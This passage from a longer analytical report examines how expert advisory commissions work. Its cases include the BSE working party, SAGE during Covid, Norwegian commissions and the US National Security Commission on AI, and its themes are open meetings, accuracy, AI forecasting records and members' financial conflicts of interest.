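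The researchers found both discipline and conformity. Newer members covered more topics when discussing the economy, but kept closer to the chairman's themes when discussing what to do about it. To compare the two effects, the researchers measured a member's influence by whether colleagues later took up the topics that member had raised. By this measure, discipline outweighed conformity.

These findings are compatible, because members can prepare better and still object less. But neither study measured whether members withheld relevant facts, and a member's influence on her colleagues is only a rough sign that what she said was useful. The FOMC is also very different from a temporary advisory commission. It is a standing body of experts that makes decisions, its members deal with the same question at every meeting, and none of them represents a company. When a company executive speaks at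 an advisory commission's public meeting, investors, customers and competitors may hear her immediately, whereas FOMC transcripts are released five years later. Publicity could well make her hold back more than a central banker would.

The lawyer Alexander Capron viewed open meetings more favorably. He directed the staff of the President's Commission, the US bioethics commission that closed in 1983, and like other federal advisory bodies it had to deliberate in public. He wrote that new commissioners are often wary of this rule, but that speaking on the record has usually made members and witnesses more careful to be accurate, relevant and clear. This resembles the discipline effect at the Fed.

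Capron also saw members change their minds. When the President's Commission began its report on life-sustaining treatment, some commissioners believed that doctors must never withdraw it. The commissioners started from a principle they all accepted, that patients may refuse care that would not give them an outcome they value, and views changed as they worked through other aspects of end-of-life care. This is evidence against the idea that people cannot reconsider in public. But Capron was judging his own commission and could not compare it with a version that met in private, and most of its members had no employer with money at stake.

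Capron had a different experience at the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. Five health care associations name three-quarters of its thirty members, and Capron served for eighteen years as one of the members who represent the public. He observed that a body works very differently when its members feel directly accountable to outside organisations. He did not say how, but a representative who concedes a point probably has to explain it to the people who sent her. If they can watch the meeting, she has even more reason not to concede. So publicity may improve the work of experts who serve in a personal capacity but make stakeholder representatives more rigid, though none of these studies compared the two.

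### How the AI commission's meetings became public

FACA, the US law behind the balance rule, is also why the bioethicists had to meet in public. It requires a committee to announce its meetings in advance, open them to the public, and make its papers available without waiting for a request. Meetings can be closed for certain reasons, such as protecting classified information.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), several of whose members worked for technology companies, did not at first follow these rules. Critics complained that it acknowledged meetings only after holding them (Levine, 2020, *Increasing Transparency at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*). By September 2019 it had held at least 13 meetings and received more than 100 briefings, all in private. That month the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research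 and campaign group, sued for access under FACA and the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request an agency's existing records.

The government first argued that NSCAI was not an agency, so the records law did not apply. Judge Trevor McFadden disagreed in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Congress had called the commission an "independent establishment" in the executive branch, and the records law covers such establishments. The government then argued that since NSCAI was an agency, it could not also be an advisory committee under FACA.

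McFadden rejected this too, in a second ruling in the same case (2020). Congress had created the commission to give advice, which is what FACA covers, and the same statute exempted other bodies from FACA but not this one. He also rejected the government's last argument, that the commission fell under FACA's exclusion for committees made up entirely of permanent federal employees. The commissioners all had other jobs, the full commission met only every other month, and it had a fixed closing date. McFadden ordered the commission to announce its meetings, open them to the public, and publish its records.

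The first public meeting took place on 20 July 2020. NSCAI's *Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2020) allowed two and a half hours for the working group chairs to present recommendations and for the full commission to debate and vote on them. The members approved all 35 unanimously, according to Broadband Breakfast's *National Security Commission on AI Votes Unanimously on Recommendations* (2020). Even without opening remarks, that left about four minutes for each recommendation, so any serious argument had probably taken place earlier.

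In October the members disagreed in public over a staff proposal for a government centre to detect and analyse AI-generated disinformation. Nextgov's *National Security AI Commission at Odds Over U.S. Response to Malign AI* (2020) reports that the chairman, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, supported everything the staff recommended and thought it was probably not enough. Andrew Moore, the head of cloud AI at Google, was not sure the commission should assume it knew how to deal with the problem. Katharina McFarland, a former Pentagon official, pointed out that nobody had clearly defined "malign AI". The commission voted to take the subject out of that quarter's report and return to it later.

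In this exchange, members admitted in front of an audience that they might be out of their depth. But this was a fairly easy test of candor, because none of their remarks revealed anything an employer would obviously want to hide.

According to NSCAI's *Final Report*, the commission held five public meetings with about 15 hours of deliberation, released more than 2,500 pages in response to records requests, and posted over 700 pages of draft material for comment. The members approved the report unanimously on 1 March 2021, in a public session that NSCAI had scheduled for one hour.

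Much of the commission's work stayed private:

- NSCAI (2020) closed its meetings on the report's classified annex, and allowed members to vote on the annex on paper.
- When it released records to EPIC, it blacked out passages that it considered part of its internal decision-making. A list of these redactions (2020) includes staff members' impressions of private meetings.
- The working groups that drafted the recommendations could still meet in private. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Drone Advisory Committee* (2021), a federal appeals court held that FACA's records rule does not cover papers that a committee's subgroups write but never give to the full committee.

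Of the gaps in open-meeting rules, the one for working groups matters most for candor. If members can settle their differences in a working group, opening the full meeting to the public may only move the frank discussion there. That protects frankness but defeats much of the purpose of the rules.

The released documents show a little of how people wrote when they expected their writing to stay private. EPIC found an unsigned report in the commission's files that called mass surveillance "a killer application" for AI, in a discussion of China. It also found that the first records from the working groups mentioned AI's risks to privacy only once. But EPIC was suing the commission and chose which documents to publicise, and an unsigned report can't show what any member believed.

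The lawsuit also does not allow a clean comparison of meetings before and after they opened to the public, because the commission was already voting on recommendations by then and there is no full public transcript of the earlier meetings. Still, outsiders can learn more about NSCAI's deliberations than about those of the EU's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which did not publish its discussions.

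### Who is able to speak

Some members stay silent because they have nothing to contribute, which looks the same to outsiders as holding back. The clearest evidence comes from the EU's banking authority and its insurance and pensions authority, which consult standing councils on financial rules. Each council has 30 members. The law reserves five seats for academics and requires the rest to be balanced between financial firms and groups such as employees, consumers and small businesses.

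Redert and Bursens (2024), in *Understanding bias better*, interviewed 13 members of these councils near the end of their terms, when they had less reason to be guarded. Eleven said the main aim of discussions was consensus or compromise, and some said a discussion had changed their own opinion. But eleven also said that they or their colleagues defended their own interests in meetings. Only three thought of themselves mainly as individuals rather than representatives. One academic said it was perhaps naive to think that members represent only themselves.

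The members' main difficulty was unequal resources. Most discussions were technical and often required inside information that only the agency and the regulated firms had. One consumer representative said that the more technical an issue became, the more the discussion was between the agency and business. A few members hardly spoke in two years, and some, without money for their own research, fell back on arguments from principle, which carried less weight.

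The imbalance was greatest in drafting. Small working groups write the first version of each opinion, and members choose whether to join. Members are not paid for this work, and the agencies cover non-business members' travel to full meetings but not to working groups. Industry representatives can ask their companies' lawyers and assistants to help, so they often write the first draft. Consumer representatives and academics have to choose a few subjects and react to the drafts on the rest.

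Thirteen interviews are a small sample, and only two were with industry representatives, who might describe the same meetings differently. Redert and Bursens also could not observe the councils at work. But their account fits the model of two opposed advisers. The councils have the opposed interests the model requires, but on technical questions they often lack a second adviser who knows the facts. A regulator who heard no objection to an industry proposal could not tell whether the consumer members agreed with it or were unable to assess it.

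The problem was smaller on some subjects. Members said that discussions of pensions, for example, could be more equal, because the councils needed to know how rules would affect ordinary savers as well as how the products worked. For more technical subjects, they wanted the agencies to reduce some members' disadvantages. The agencies could start by paying for working-group time and independent research, which would not require changing the councils' membership.

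## Technical accuracy: when a commission gets the facts right

A commission can reason well and still be wrong. Suppose a group of engineers tells a minister that an old dam has a 90 percent chance of surviving the winter, and it collapses in January. They may have read the evidence correctly, because their estimate left a 10 percent chance of collapse. Another group might overlook a crack and declare the dam safe, and the dam might survive by luck. A researcher therefore has to check a commission's claims against the evidence available at the time, as well as its forecasts against the outcome.

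It takes many forecasts to judge whether a forecaster's probabilities are accurate. If the engineers gave each of a hundred dams a 90 percent chance of holding and forty collapsed, they were badly overconfident, but a single collapse proves very little. Commissions seldom make enough forecasts for this check, and they usually express them in words rather than numbers. One reader may take "unlikely" to mean one chance in five and another one in a thousand, so the two could disagree afterwards about whether the forecast had failed.

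### Why adding members can help

The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published the best-known mathematical argument for a larger commission in 1785. Suppose the members vote on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a chemical causes cancer, and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, meaning that one member's error makes another's no more likely. A majority vote will then be right more often than any one member, and its chance of being right will approach certainty as more members of the same ability are added.

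If eleven members are each right 70 percent of the time and err for unrelated reasons, their majority is right 92 percent of the time, because it goes wrong only when at least six of them err at once. With 101 such members, the majority would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

The argument works only for competent members. Eleven people who are each right 30 percent of the time would reach a correct majority 8 percent of the time, and a larger group would do worse. Adding weak members can also make a good group less accurate. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest between AI forecasting programs and ten professional human forecasters. The team of the ten best programs almost tied with the professionals, scoring -0.26 on a scale where zero is a draw. A team of all 274 programs scored -12.08.

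### When everyone makes the same mistake

Competent experts are easier to find than experts who form their judgments independently of one another. Experts in one field have often read the same journals and trained under the same few professors, and a commission in a hurry will probably give them all the same briefing papers.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a false assumption misleads all eleven members. Each member is right 30 percent of the time when misled and 80 percent of the time otherwise. The average member is still right 70 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.7), so testing the members one by one would not reveal the problem. The majority is right 8 percent of the time when the members are misled and 99 percent of the time otherwise. Its overall accuracy is 81 percent, compared with 92 percent if the members' errors were independent.

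Adding more members of the same kind would not fix this. The majority of a very large commission would almost always be right when the assumption held and almost always wrong when it failed, so it would be right 80 percent of the time. That is slightly worse than the commission of eleven, whose majority is occasionally right by chance even when the assumption fails.

It helps to have members with different blind spots. Suppose six of a commission's eleven members come from one field and five from another, and each field has an independent 20 percent chance of being misled. The members are individually no more accurate, but both fields are wrong only 4 percent of the time.

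| Members, each right 70% of the time | Independent mistakes | One field, one shared assumption | Two fields, each with its own assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 11 | 92% | 81% | 84% |
| 101 | More than 99.9% | 80% | 92% |
| Very large number | Almost 100% | 80% | 96% |

At the size of a real commission, the gain from a second field is only three percentage points, but that figure is for members who vote without talking to each other. In practice, a member who knows that an assumption is false can explain why, and may change ten other votes. Discussion can also do harm, since a confident chairman may persuade ten others to accept an error they would otherwise have avoided.

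### The Southwood Working Party on mad cow disease

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, slowly destroys the brains of cattle. British government vets identified it in 1986. It resembled scrapie, a sheep disease, and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a rare and fatal human disease. In April 1988 ministers appointed a small working party under the Oxford zoologist Sir Richard Southwood to advise on the danger.

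The other members were a virologist, a neurologist and a veterinary scientist, all eminent. None of the four had active research experience of spongiform diseases, according to the magazine The Scientist. Several scientists with that experience worked at a research unit in Edinburgh. The microbiologist Hugh Pennington, reviewing the later public inquiry in the London Review of Books, remarked that some Scottish scientists, Welsh doctors and Northern Irish vets remained on the periphery despite their extraordinary expertise.

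Some of the working party's advice was very good. After their first meeting, in June 1988, the members recommended destroying the carcasses of visibly sick cattle, which farmers could still sell for food. The government ordered this within two months. The members also supported a new ban on feeding cattle the ground-up remains of other cattle and sheep. Contaminated feed was spreading the disease, and the ban eventually brought the epidemic under control.

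Their forecasts were much worse. In their February 1989 report to ministers, they expected roughly 17,000 to 20,000 cattle to develop BSE, but the UK went on to confirm more than 180,000. They also judged it "most unlikely" that the disease would affect human health. In 1996 doctors identified a new form of CJD that people had probably caught by eating infected beef products, and it has since killed 178 people in the UK.

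The error about human health came largely from the members' assumption that BSE was probably scrapie that had spread to cattle through feed. People had eaten sheep with scrapie for two centuries without apparent harm, so BSE seemed unlikely to harm them either. In 2000, the public inquiry under Lord Phillips concluded that BSE had probably not come from scrapie. Even if it had, the apparent safety of eating infected sheep was poor evidence about infected cattle, because laboratory researchers already knew that an agent of this kind can become able to infect different species after it passes through a new host. A specialist on the working party would have been well placed to point this out.

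The report was also inconsistent. The members advised makers of baby food to leave out certain cattle organs, because animals could be infected before they looked ill, but they gave no such advice about food for adults. Phillips criticised them for this. In November 1989 the government banned the riskiest organs from all human food.

The members warned that if they were wrong about the risk, the implications would be "extremely serious". Phillips found that ministers and officials lost sight of this warning and for years cited the report as scientific proof that beef was safe, when it gave only a provisional opinion. The members' eminence probably made it easier to cite the report this way. The working party had also finished its work, so it could not correct the people who misquoted it.

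The lack of a specialist may not be the only explanation. Southwood told the Phillips inquiry that before the work began, the top civil servant at the agriculture ministry said he hoped the recommendations would not increase public spending. Farmers Weekly's *BSE Inquiry* (1998) reports that the civil servant, Sir Derek Andrews, disputed this and said there was no record of anything like it. If Southwood remembered correctly, the members may have held back on costly precautions for a reason unrelated to what they knew.

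### The specialists who followed

The working party recommended a second committee, on research, and the government set one up under the virologist David Tyrrell in 1989. Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament, lists the committee's members, including Richard Kimberlin, a former director of the Edinburgh research unit, and Robert Will, an Edinburgh neurologist who studied CJD.

The specialists on the new committee knew that evidence of human infection would first appear in CJD cases, so they gave high priority to monitoring every case in Britain. Will ran the surveillance unit that the government created in 1990, and in 1996 he and his colleagues identified a new form of the disease.

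The specialists were not much better at estimating the risk, however. Tyrrell's committee hoped that monitoring would provide reassurance. In 1990 its successor, which he also chaired, told the government there was no scientific justification for avoiding British beef. Most of the specialists still seem to have held the shared assumption, even though they had helped set up the monitoring that could show it was false.

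This comparison is a limited test of how membership affects advice. Tyrrell's first committee had a different task from Southwood's and could start from Southwood's report. Officials might also have set up a surveillance unit without Tyrrell's committee.

### SAGE and the wrong pandemic

In an emergency, the UK government convenes the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), choosing the participants to suit the problem. Unlike Southwood's group, SAGE had leading specialists in the relevant fields when it began to meet about Covid-19 in January 2020. Experts in epidemics and respiratory viruses attended, along with doctors, mathematicians and behavioural scientists. Specialist subgroups did much of the detailed work.

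SAGE nevertheless made at least two important errors in March 2020. According to its minutes for 13 March, participants unanimously agreed that trying to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak, and they thought it nearly certain that China would have one when it relaxed its restrictions. China reopened Wuhan in April and had no nationwide second wave until it abandoned its Covid controls at the end of 2022.

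SAGE also misjudged how fast the epidemic was growing. In the middle of the month, it believed that UK cases might be doubling every five or six days. A week later, it estimated that the number of patients in intensive care was doubling every three to four days. In two weeks, an epidemic grows fivefold if it doubles every six days and 25-fold if it doubles every three. The agreement between several university teams' models must have reassured SAGE, but the models all depended on the same sparse test results, so they could easily all be wrong.

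Two House of Commons committees examined these decisions in *Coronavirus: lessons learned to date* (October 2021). They concluded that the slow, gradual response in the first weeks had been wrong. They took the agreement between scientists and ministers on this response as a sign of "a degree of groupthink" that had made Britain less open to other countries' approaches. They wanted SAGE to include more people from abroad, especially from places with experience of similar diseases. SAGE had brought together many disciplines, but most of its participants worked in British institutions that had spent years planning for influenza.

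The public inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic traced the problem to that planning. Its *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government had one pandemic strategy, written in 2011 for influenza, and virtually abandoned it when faced with a different virus. The report's criticism of groupthink concerns advisers in the years before the pandemic, so it isn't direct evidence about SAGE's meetings in 2020, though SAGE had to start from the plans those advisers left.

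Hallett also gives causes that changing the members would not remove. Advisers had too little freedom to dissent and faced too little outside challenge. Ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and didn't question enough of what they heard. The inquiry's second report, in November 2025, did recommend changing how SAGE's members are chosen, by recruiting experts openly.

"Groupthink" is an easy diagnosis after a failure. If SAGE had been unanimous and right, people would have praised its clear consensus. A better test would compare SAGE with a similar group that had a different mix of members and faced the same virus. France and Spain had their own advisers and also waited until mid-March to lock down, which suggests that the mistaken assumptions were common well beyond SAGE. Their delay also supports the Commons committees' suggestion, because an adviser from South Korea or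 Taiwan might have questioned assumptions that a French one would have shared.

### A score for a thousand commissions

Two British failures are too few to show how membership usually affects accuracy. In *The epistemic quality of expert bodies*, Holst and Christensen (2023) studied the 1,073 temporary Norwegian commissions that reported between 1972 and 2018. "Epistemic quality" means how well advice rests on facts and sound reasoning. Holst and Christensen measured conditions that ought to produce it, since nobody has a good way to grade a thousand reports for the quality itself.

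They wanted experts to follow sound rules of inquiry, face criticism from people outside their field, and work in diverse groups with enough independence from politicians. They derived countable indicators from these requirements. A commission scores well if it includes a substantial number of scientists from more than one discipline, along with civil servants and affected groups.

On most of these indicators, Norwegian commissions improved:

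| Indicator | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Members who were scientists | 7% | 30% |
| Chairs who were scientists | 12% | 41% |
| Commissions with scientists from at least two fields | 8% | 60% |
| Commissions with scientists, civil servants and interest groups together | 13% | 45% |

Some of the rise in multi-field commissions follows automatically from having more scientists. The fields also became more alike, as economists and other social scientists went from about a third of all scientist members to nearly 60 percent, while the combined share from medicine, engineering and the natural sciences fell from 45 percent to 14 percent. Holst and Christensen say that changes in the commissions' subjects explain only a little of the shift towards social science. They give no separate figures for commissions on technology, which may still have many engineers.

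The study cannot show whether better-scoring commissions gave more accurate advice, and was not designed to. The researchers also assume that most scientists care more about the truth than about a sponsor or a party, which they consider reasonable in Norway but more doubtful in a polarised country such as the United States.

The Southwood Working Party would have scored well on both counts, despite having no specialist in the disease. All its members were scientists, and under the Norwegian categories they came from two fields, natural science and medicine. Holst and Christensen acknowledge that their figures do not show whether a commission had the most relevant disciplines. A researcher could improve the measure by recording whether at least one member had published on the exact question. But when companies develop a technology in private, the people who know most about it may have published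 very little.

### Who predicted the pace of AI?

A commission on a new technology has to forecast, since its recommendations may take effect years after it reports. Holst and Christensen cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which many experts forecast poorly. Tetlock later helped identify "superforecasters", people from many occupations who predict world events unusually well. An official might conclude that a commission on AI could rely on good generalists and independent academics instead of people from AI companies, who have a stake in its recommendations.

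The recent record on AI counts against that conclusion. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with about 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, since what they predicted for the next six months tended to happen within six to 18 months.

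| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 AI researchers (median, December 2024) | AI would solve an unsolved maths problem, such as one of the famous Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054 | It had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic would together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | They were earning at a rate of $100 billion by July |
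| Todd himself | AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026 | It scored 94% by September |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress | The largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026 | Anthropic was earning about $65 billion |

Although the forecasters got some things wrong, most of them, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Commissions need to predict both a machine's capabilities and its effects on society, which require different skills.

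Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, was one of the few people to foresee AI's progress in mathematics. When he predicted it in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". A rule against members with a financial interest in AI would probably have excluded Schmidt from any commission that met that summer.

These results are weaker evidence for insiders than they first appear. Progress sped up after 2024. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. If other forecasters did the same, their many misses came mostly from one shared mistake, and averaging more of their forecasts would not have corrected it.

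Anyone who predicts rapid progress will also look accurate over an 18-month period of rapid progress, whether the prediction came from knowledge or habit. Company leaders have commercial reasons to make such predictions, because they attract investors. In the mid-2010s, several car company executives promised driverless cars by about 2020. Like the leaders of AI companies, they had inside knowledge, but their predictions were years too early. A slowdown in AI progress would be a better test of whether the leaders of AI companies are well informed or merely optimistic.

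AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which grades prominent public predictions, shows a less flattering record. By August 2026 it had settled five predictions, and four had failed. Three of the failed predictions came from company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had expected AI to write 90 percent of code in 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI had expected AI agents to join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk had expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of it. These failures are compatible with Todd's finding, since the website counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a failure. The sample is also very small, and it is unrepresentative because the predictions were chosen for their prominence.

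Together, the two records suggest that AI company leaders usually expect developments too early and most other people expect them too late. This is a good reason to include both on a commission, since each group can catch errors the other misses. An all-academic commission in early 2025 would probably have planned for slower progress than occurred.

A company's chief scientist may know better than anyone what the next model can do and still have reason to play down its dangers, so technical knowledge alone is not a reason for a commission to trust insiders on everything. Researchers have to study separately whether financial ties change how members vote. Members also bargain over which forecasts to publish, and the EU's expert group on AI removed a passage about long-term risks from its ethics guidelines. As a modest precaution, a commission could ask every member at the start for dated forecasts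 with probabilities, and publish them with the report. Readers could then check which members had been right, and the next minister to appoint a commission could choose members by their forecasting record rather than their reputation.

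## Experts with a financial stake: the US National Security Commission on AI

Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), thinks the AI industry should take the lead in writing its own rules because, in his view, nobody outside it can understand what the technology makes possible (Hetzner, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation*). If Schmidt is right, a commission on AI needs experts with a financial stake in the industry, because their knowledge and their stake usually come from the same job.

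The case for appointing experts with a financial stake starts from the premise that a commission needs unpublished facts and that company staff know them. This is easy to accept for AI, but Schmidt overstates it, because researchers in universities and government laboratories can follow a technical explanation once someone gives them one.

The case also assumes that company staff will share what they know, which is less certain. They have a duty of confidentiality to their employers, and even an honest adviser with a financial stake has reason to be vague.

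Finally, the case depends on the commission needing these people as members, when it could call them as witnesses. Membership does have advantages, since a witness answers only the questions that someone thinks to ask, while a member can correct a colleague's mistake a year later, when the commission is drafting its report. But a member also votes and helps write the report, and knowing the facts better than others justifies a place in the discussion but not the power to decide what to recommend.

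The case against appointing people with a financial stake starts from the premise that some recommendations would make money for them or their employers. Outsiders can usually check this, but it is much harder to show that the money changes what a member recommends. An executive who wants the government to spend more on AI may have joined the industry because she already thought AI was important, and she may be right.

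Critics must also assume that other commissioners won't correct a member who has a financial stake. If Schmidt is right that outsiders can't understand the technology, outsiders on the commission can't recognise self-serving advice about it either. So when a commission has a greater need for insiders, its other members are less able to check their advice.

### How Congress filled the seats

In March 2018 Representative Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, introduced a bill to create the commission. Congress included it that summer in the defence authorisation act for 2019, the annual law that sets US defence policy. The act required the commission to recommend ways to "advance the development" of AI for national security. It also listed subjects to examine, including research investment, the workforce, ethics and the risks of military use. A commission with these instructions would probably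 have called for more spending on AI whoever its members were.

The act gave twelve of the fifteen seats to Congress. The armed services, commerce and intelligence committees of each chamber got two seats each, one for the committee's chairman and one for its senior member from the other party to fill. The defense secretary chose two more members and the commerce secretary chose one. Inside Defense and NSCAI list the results:

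| Commissioner | Background | Appointer |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt (chair) | Former chief executive of Google | Republican, House Armed Services |
| Robert Work (vice chair) | Former deputy secretary of defense | Democrat, Senate Armed Services |
| Safra Catz | Chief executive of Oracle | Republican, House Intelligence |
| Steve Chien | AI researcher at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Democrat, House Intelligence |
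| Mignon Clyburn | Former federal communications regulator | Democrat, House Energy and Commerce |
| Chris Darby | Head of In-Q-Tel, a venture fund backed by the CIA | Democrat, Senate Intelligence |
| Ken Ford | Head of a Florida research institute | Democrat, Senate Commerce |
| José-Marie Griffiths | President of Dakota State University | Republican, Senate Commerce |
| Eric Horvitz | Director of Microsoft's research laboratories | Democrat, House Armed Services |
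| Andy Jassy | Chief executive of Amazon Web Services | Republican, House Energy and Commerce |
| Gilman Louie | Venture capitalist and founder of In-Q-Tel | Commerce secretary |
| William Mark | Head of computing research at SRI International | Defense secretary |
| Jason Matheny | Former head of the intelligence agencies' research arm | Republican, Senate Intelligence |
| Katharina McFarland | Former assistant secretary of defense | Republican, Senate Armed Services |
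| Andrew Moore | Head of AI at Google Cloud | Defense secretary |

This arrangement balanced the congressional appointees by party but did not ensure a balance of interests. Neither the judiciary committees, which deal with civil liberties, nor the committees responsible for labour could appoint members.

The selection effect here differs from the one on the vaccine committee, where a single health secretary chose the new members. Fourteen people made NSCAI's appointments, so none of them could choose the overall mix, and nobody was responsible for it. Four rival cloud-computing companies could each end up with an executive on the commission without anyone having planned it.

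Senator Mark Warner first chose a fellow senator, Martin Heinrich, for the commission, but the Senate's ethics committee advised that Heinrich could not serve. Warner replaced him with Darby, whose fund invests in technology companies.

### Was it an industry commission?

Critics have objected to Schmidt's chairmanship and to the number of members from cloud companies. Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, has replied that most of the commissioners did not come from the technology industry.

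Whether he is right depends on who counts as industry. Four commissioners were executives at Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Oracle when they joined. Schmidt, who was still a technical adviser to the board of Google's parent company in September 2020, is a fifth. Louie and Darby, who both funded technology companies, bring the total to seven. Louie also sat on advisory boards at Google and at the weapons maker Lockheed Martin. The total reaches eight, a majority, only under a very broad definition that includes Mark because SRI does research under contract.

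Bajraktari's reply is correct by most reasonable ways of counting the members, but it doesn't answer the criticism. A majority of seats matters most when members outvote each other, and NSCAI's members agreed on nearly everything. On a commission like that, the people who run the working groups and shape the first drafts may have more influence than their share of the votes would give them.

Executives led some of the commission's most important groups. The commission began with four groups, according to C4ISRNET's *National security commission will offer big AI report in 2021* (2019). Moore of Google led the group on American leadership in AI research, Catz of Oracle led another, and Griffiths, a university president, led the one on the workforce.

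NSCAI's *Summary of Conclusions* (2020) records a four-hour meeting at the Pentagon in June 2019, at which Moore's group discussed how much the government was spending on AI research. The commissioners present were Moore, Schmidt and Horvitz, and no commissioner from a university or a government laboratory attended. A larger government research budget could pay for computing from the companies these three worked for or advised, and for training researchers whom those companies might hire.

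### Holdings, disclosure and recusal

The commissioners were special government employees, so they had to disclose their finances to ethics officials. The public could not see the forms, and the government withheld all of Schmidt's. His was 38 pages long, while most are no more than a dozen, according to EPIC, the campaign group that sued the commission for its records.

Outsiders have identified some of Schmidt's investments. In *Playing Both Sides*, an analysis for EPIC, Winters (2022) lists an early investment in Rebellion Defense, which builds AI for the military, a stake in the start-up Abacus.AI, and a fifth of the hedge fund D. E. Shaw. Winters describes his holdings in 2022 and does not say which he had while he chaired the commission. But according to a 2022 article from MIT Sloan, Schmidt had recently drawn attention for not publicly disclosing investments in several AI start-ups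 while he was chairman.

The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry While Warning U.S* found that in 2019 Schmidt's private foundation put nearly $17 million into a fund that channels money to Hillhouse Capital, a large investor in Chinese AI companies. Two years later, NSCAI's final report presented Hillhouse as an example of the challenge facing the West, which was unlikely to protect the foundation's investment. Critics could still argue that warnings about China encouraged the US government to spend more on AI, which might have been worth much more to Schmidt than his foundation's share in one fund.

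The same investigation found that an employee of Schmidt's venture fund had asked NSCAI's staff to suggest people he could meet "in a personal capacity" on a trip to China. The commission's research director was willing to help. Ethics rules forbid special government employees to use staff time for private purposes, so the request may have been improper, but it is not evidence that Schmidt's investments influenced the commission's advice.

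Recusal was the main safeguard at the final vote. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report on how to maintain* reports that Moore and Horvitz abstained on chapters 2 and 11. Chapter 2 covered the technical foundations the military would need, and chapter 11 covered investment in AI research. Horvitz told reporters he had stayed out of recommendations on the government's relations with the private sector to avoid a conflict of interest or the appearance of one.

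VentureBeat mentions no other abstentions, though Jassy and Catz also ran companies that sold cloud services. Abstaining from the final vote does little to limit a member's influence on earlier work. Moore declined to vote on the chapter about research investment, but he had led the group that started work on the subject.

### Who was not there

No commissioner worked for a civil liberties group, a trade union or an organisation opposed to military AI. Clyburn came closest to speaking for the public, since she had spent nine years as a communications regulator and had worked to widen internet access. John Davisson, a lawyer at EPIC, told Nextgov that the commission needed more human rights advocates. He accepted that industry deserved a voice, but he thought the report covered far more than the Pentagon's dealings with its suppliers, including uses of AI that affect everyone (Nextgov, *Lawmakers,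 Experts, Industry Highlight Need for Ethics After Defense Commission Releases Final*).

The commission defended itself by saying it had consulted widely. In Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021), Horvitz answers a question about bias by citing the commission's work with academics and civil society groups. In *Letter from the Executive Director*, Bajraktari says the staff and members spoke to hundreds of people from companies, universities, government and civil society.

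If the commission could learn what civil liberties groups knew by consulting them, it should have been able to do the same with Amazon and Oracle. The commission could answer that technical knowledge takes longer to pass on than a legal argument. That is plausible for researchers such as Moore and Horvitz, but less so for a chief executive who has little time to explain how a model works.

Some outside suggestions resemble what the commission later recommended. In *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020), GCRI, the Future of Life Institute and CHAI, which all study the dangers of advanced technology, warned against making great-power competition the only focus of policy. They wanted more attention to pandemics, arms races and accidental escalation. The commission's final report made biosecurity a top priority and called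 for talks with rival countries about how AI might destabilise a crisis. The commissioners may have reached these positions independently.

The same groups asked the commission's members to publish separate findings if they could not agree about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator. The final report took a single position, against a global ban. Agreement would have been much harder to reach if the commission had included an opponent of military AI.

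The commission recommended a task force to study legal limits on the government's own use of AI, instead of proposing limits itself. Davisson called this disappointing, because he thought the question was part of the commission's job. He praised other recommendations, such as mandatory risk assessments for government AI systems and a stronger privacy oversight board.

### Did the advice favour members' companies?

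*Joint Written Testimony* (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021) summarised the final report for Congress, and VentureBeat's account describes further proposals. The second column below is a judgement about who stood to gain, not a finding from either source.

| Recommendation | Likely effect on members' companies and investments |
|---|---|
| A national research infrastructure with cloud computing for scientists | Gain for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which could sell the computing |
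| Faster adoption of AI by the military and intelligence agencies | Gain for the same companies and for military AI start-ups |
| Green cards for everyone who earns an AI doctorate at a US university | Gain, since they would have more researchers to hire |
| No global ban on autonomous weapons | Gain for companies that sell AI to the military |
| A government academy to train technologists | Mixed, since they would have a better-informed customer but more competition for staff |
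| Tighter export controls and more disclosure by investors from rival countries | Mostly a cost for companies with Chinese customers or investors |
| A $1 billion organisation, formed by private industry, to address inequality | A cost if members' companies paid for it |

The gains are larger than the costs, but the commissioners did not recommend only what would benefit their employers. They warned that a few companies were coming to dominate AI and that this was stifling competition. The commissioners who were executives at some of those companies had no commercial reason to say so. However, part of their remedy was publicly funded computing for more researchers, which the same companies were well placed to supply.

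An adviser with no financial stake might have recommended much of this too. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) called for the government to immediately double its spending on non-defence AI research to $2 billion. President Trump's budget had already proposed to double it by 2022.

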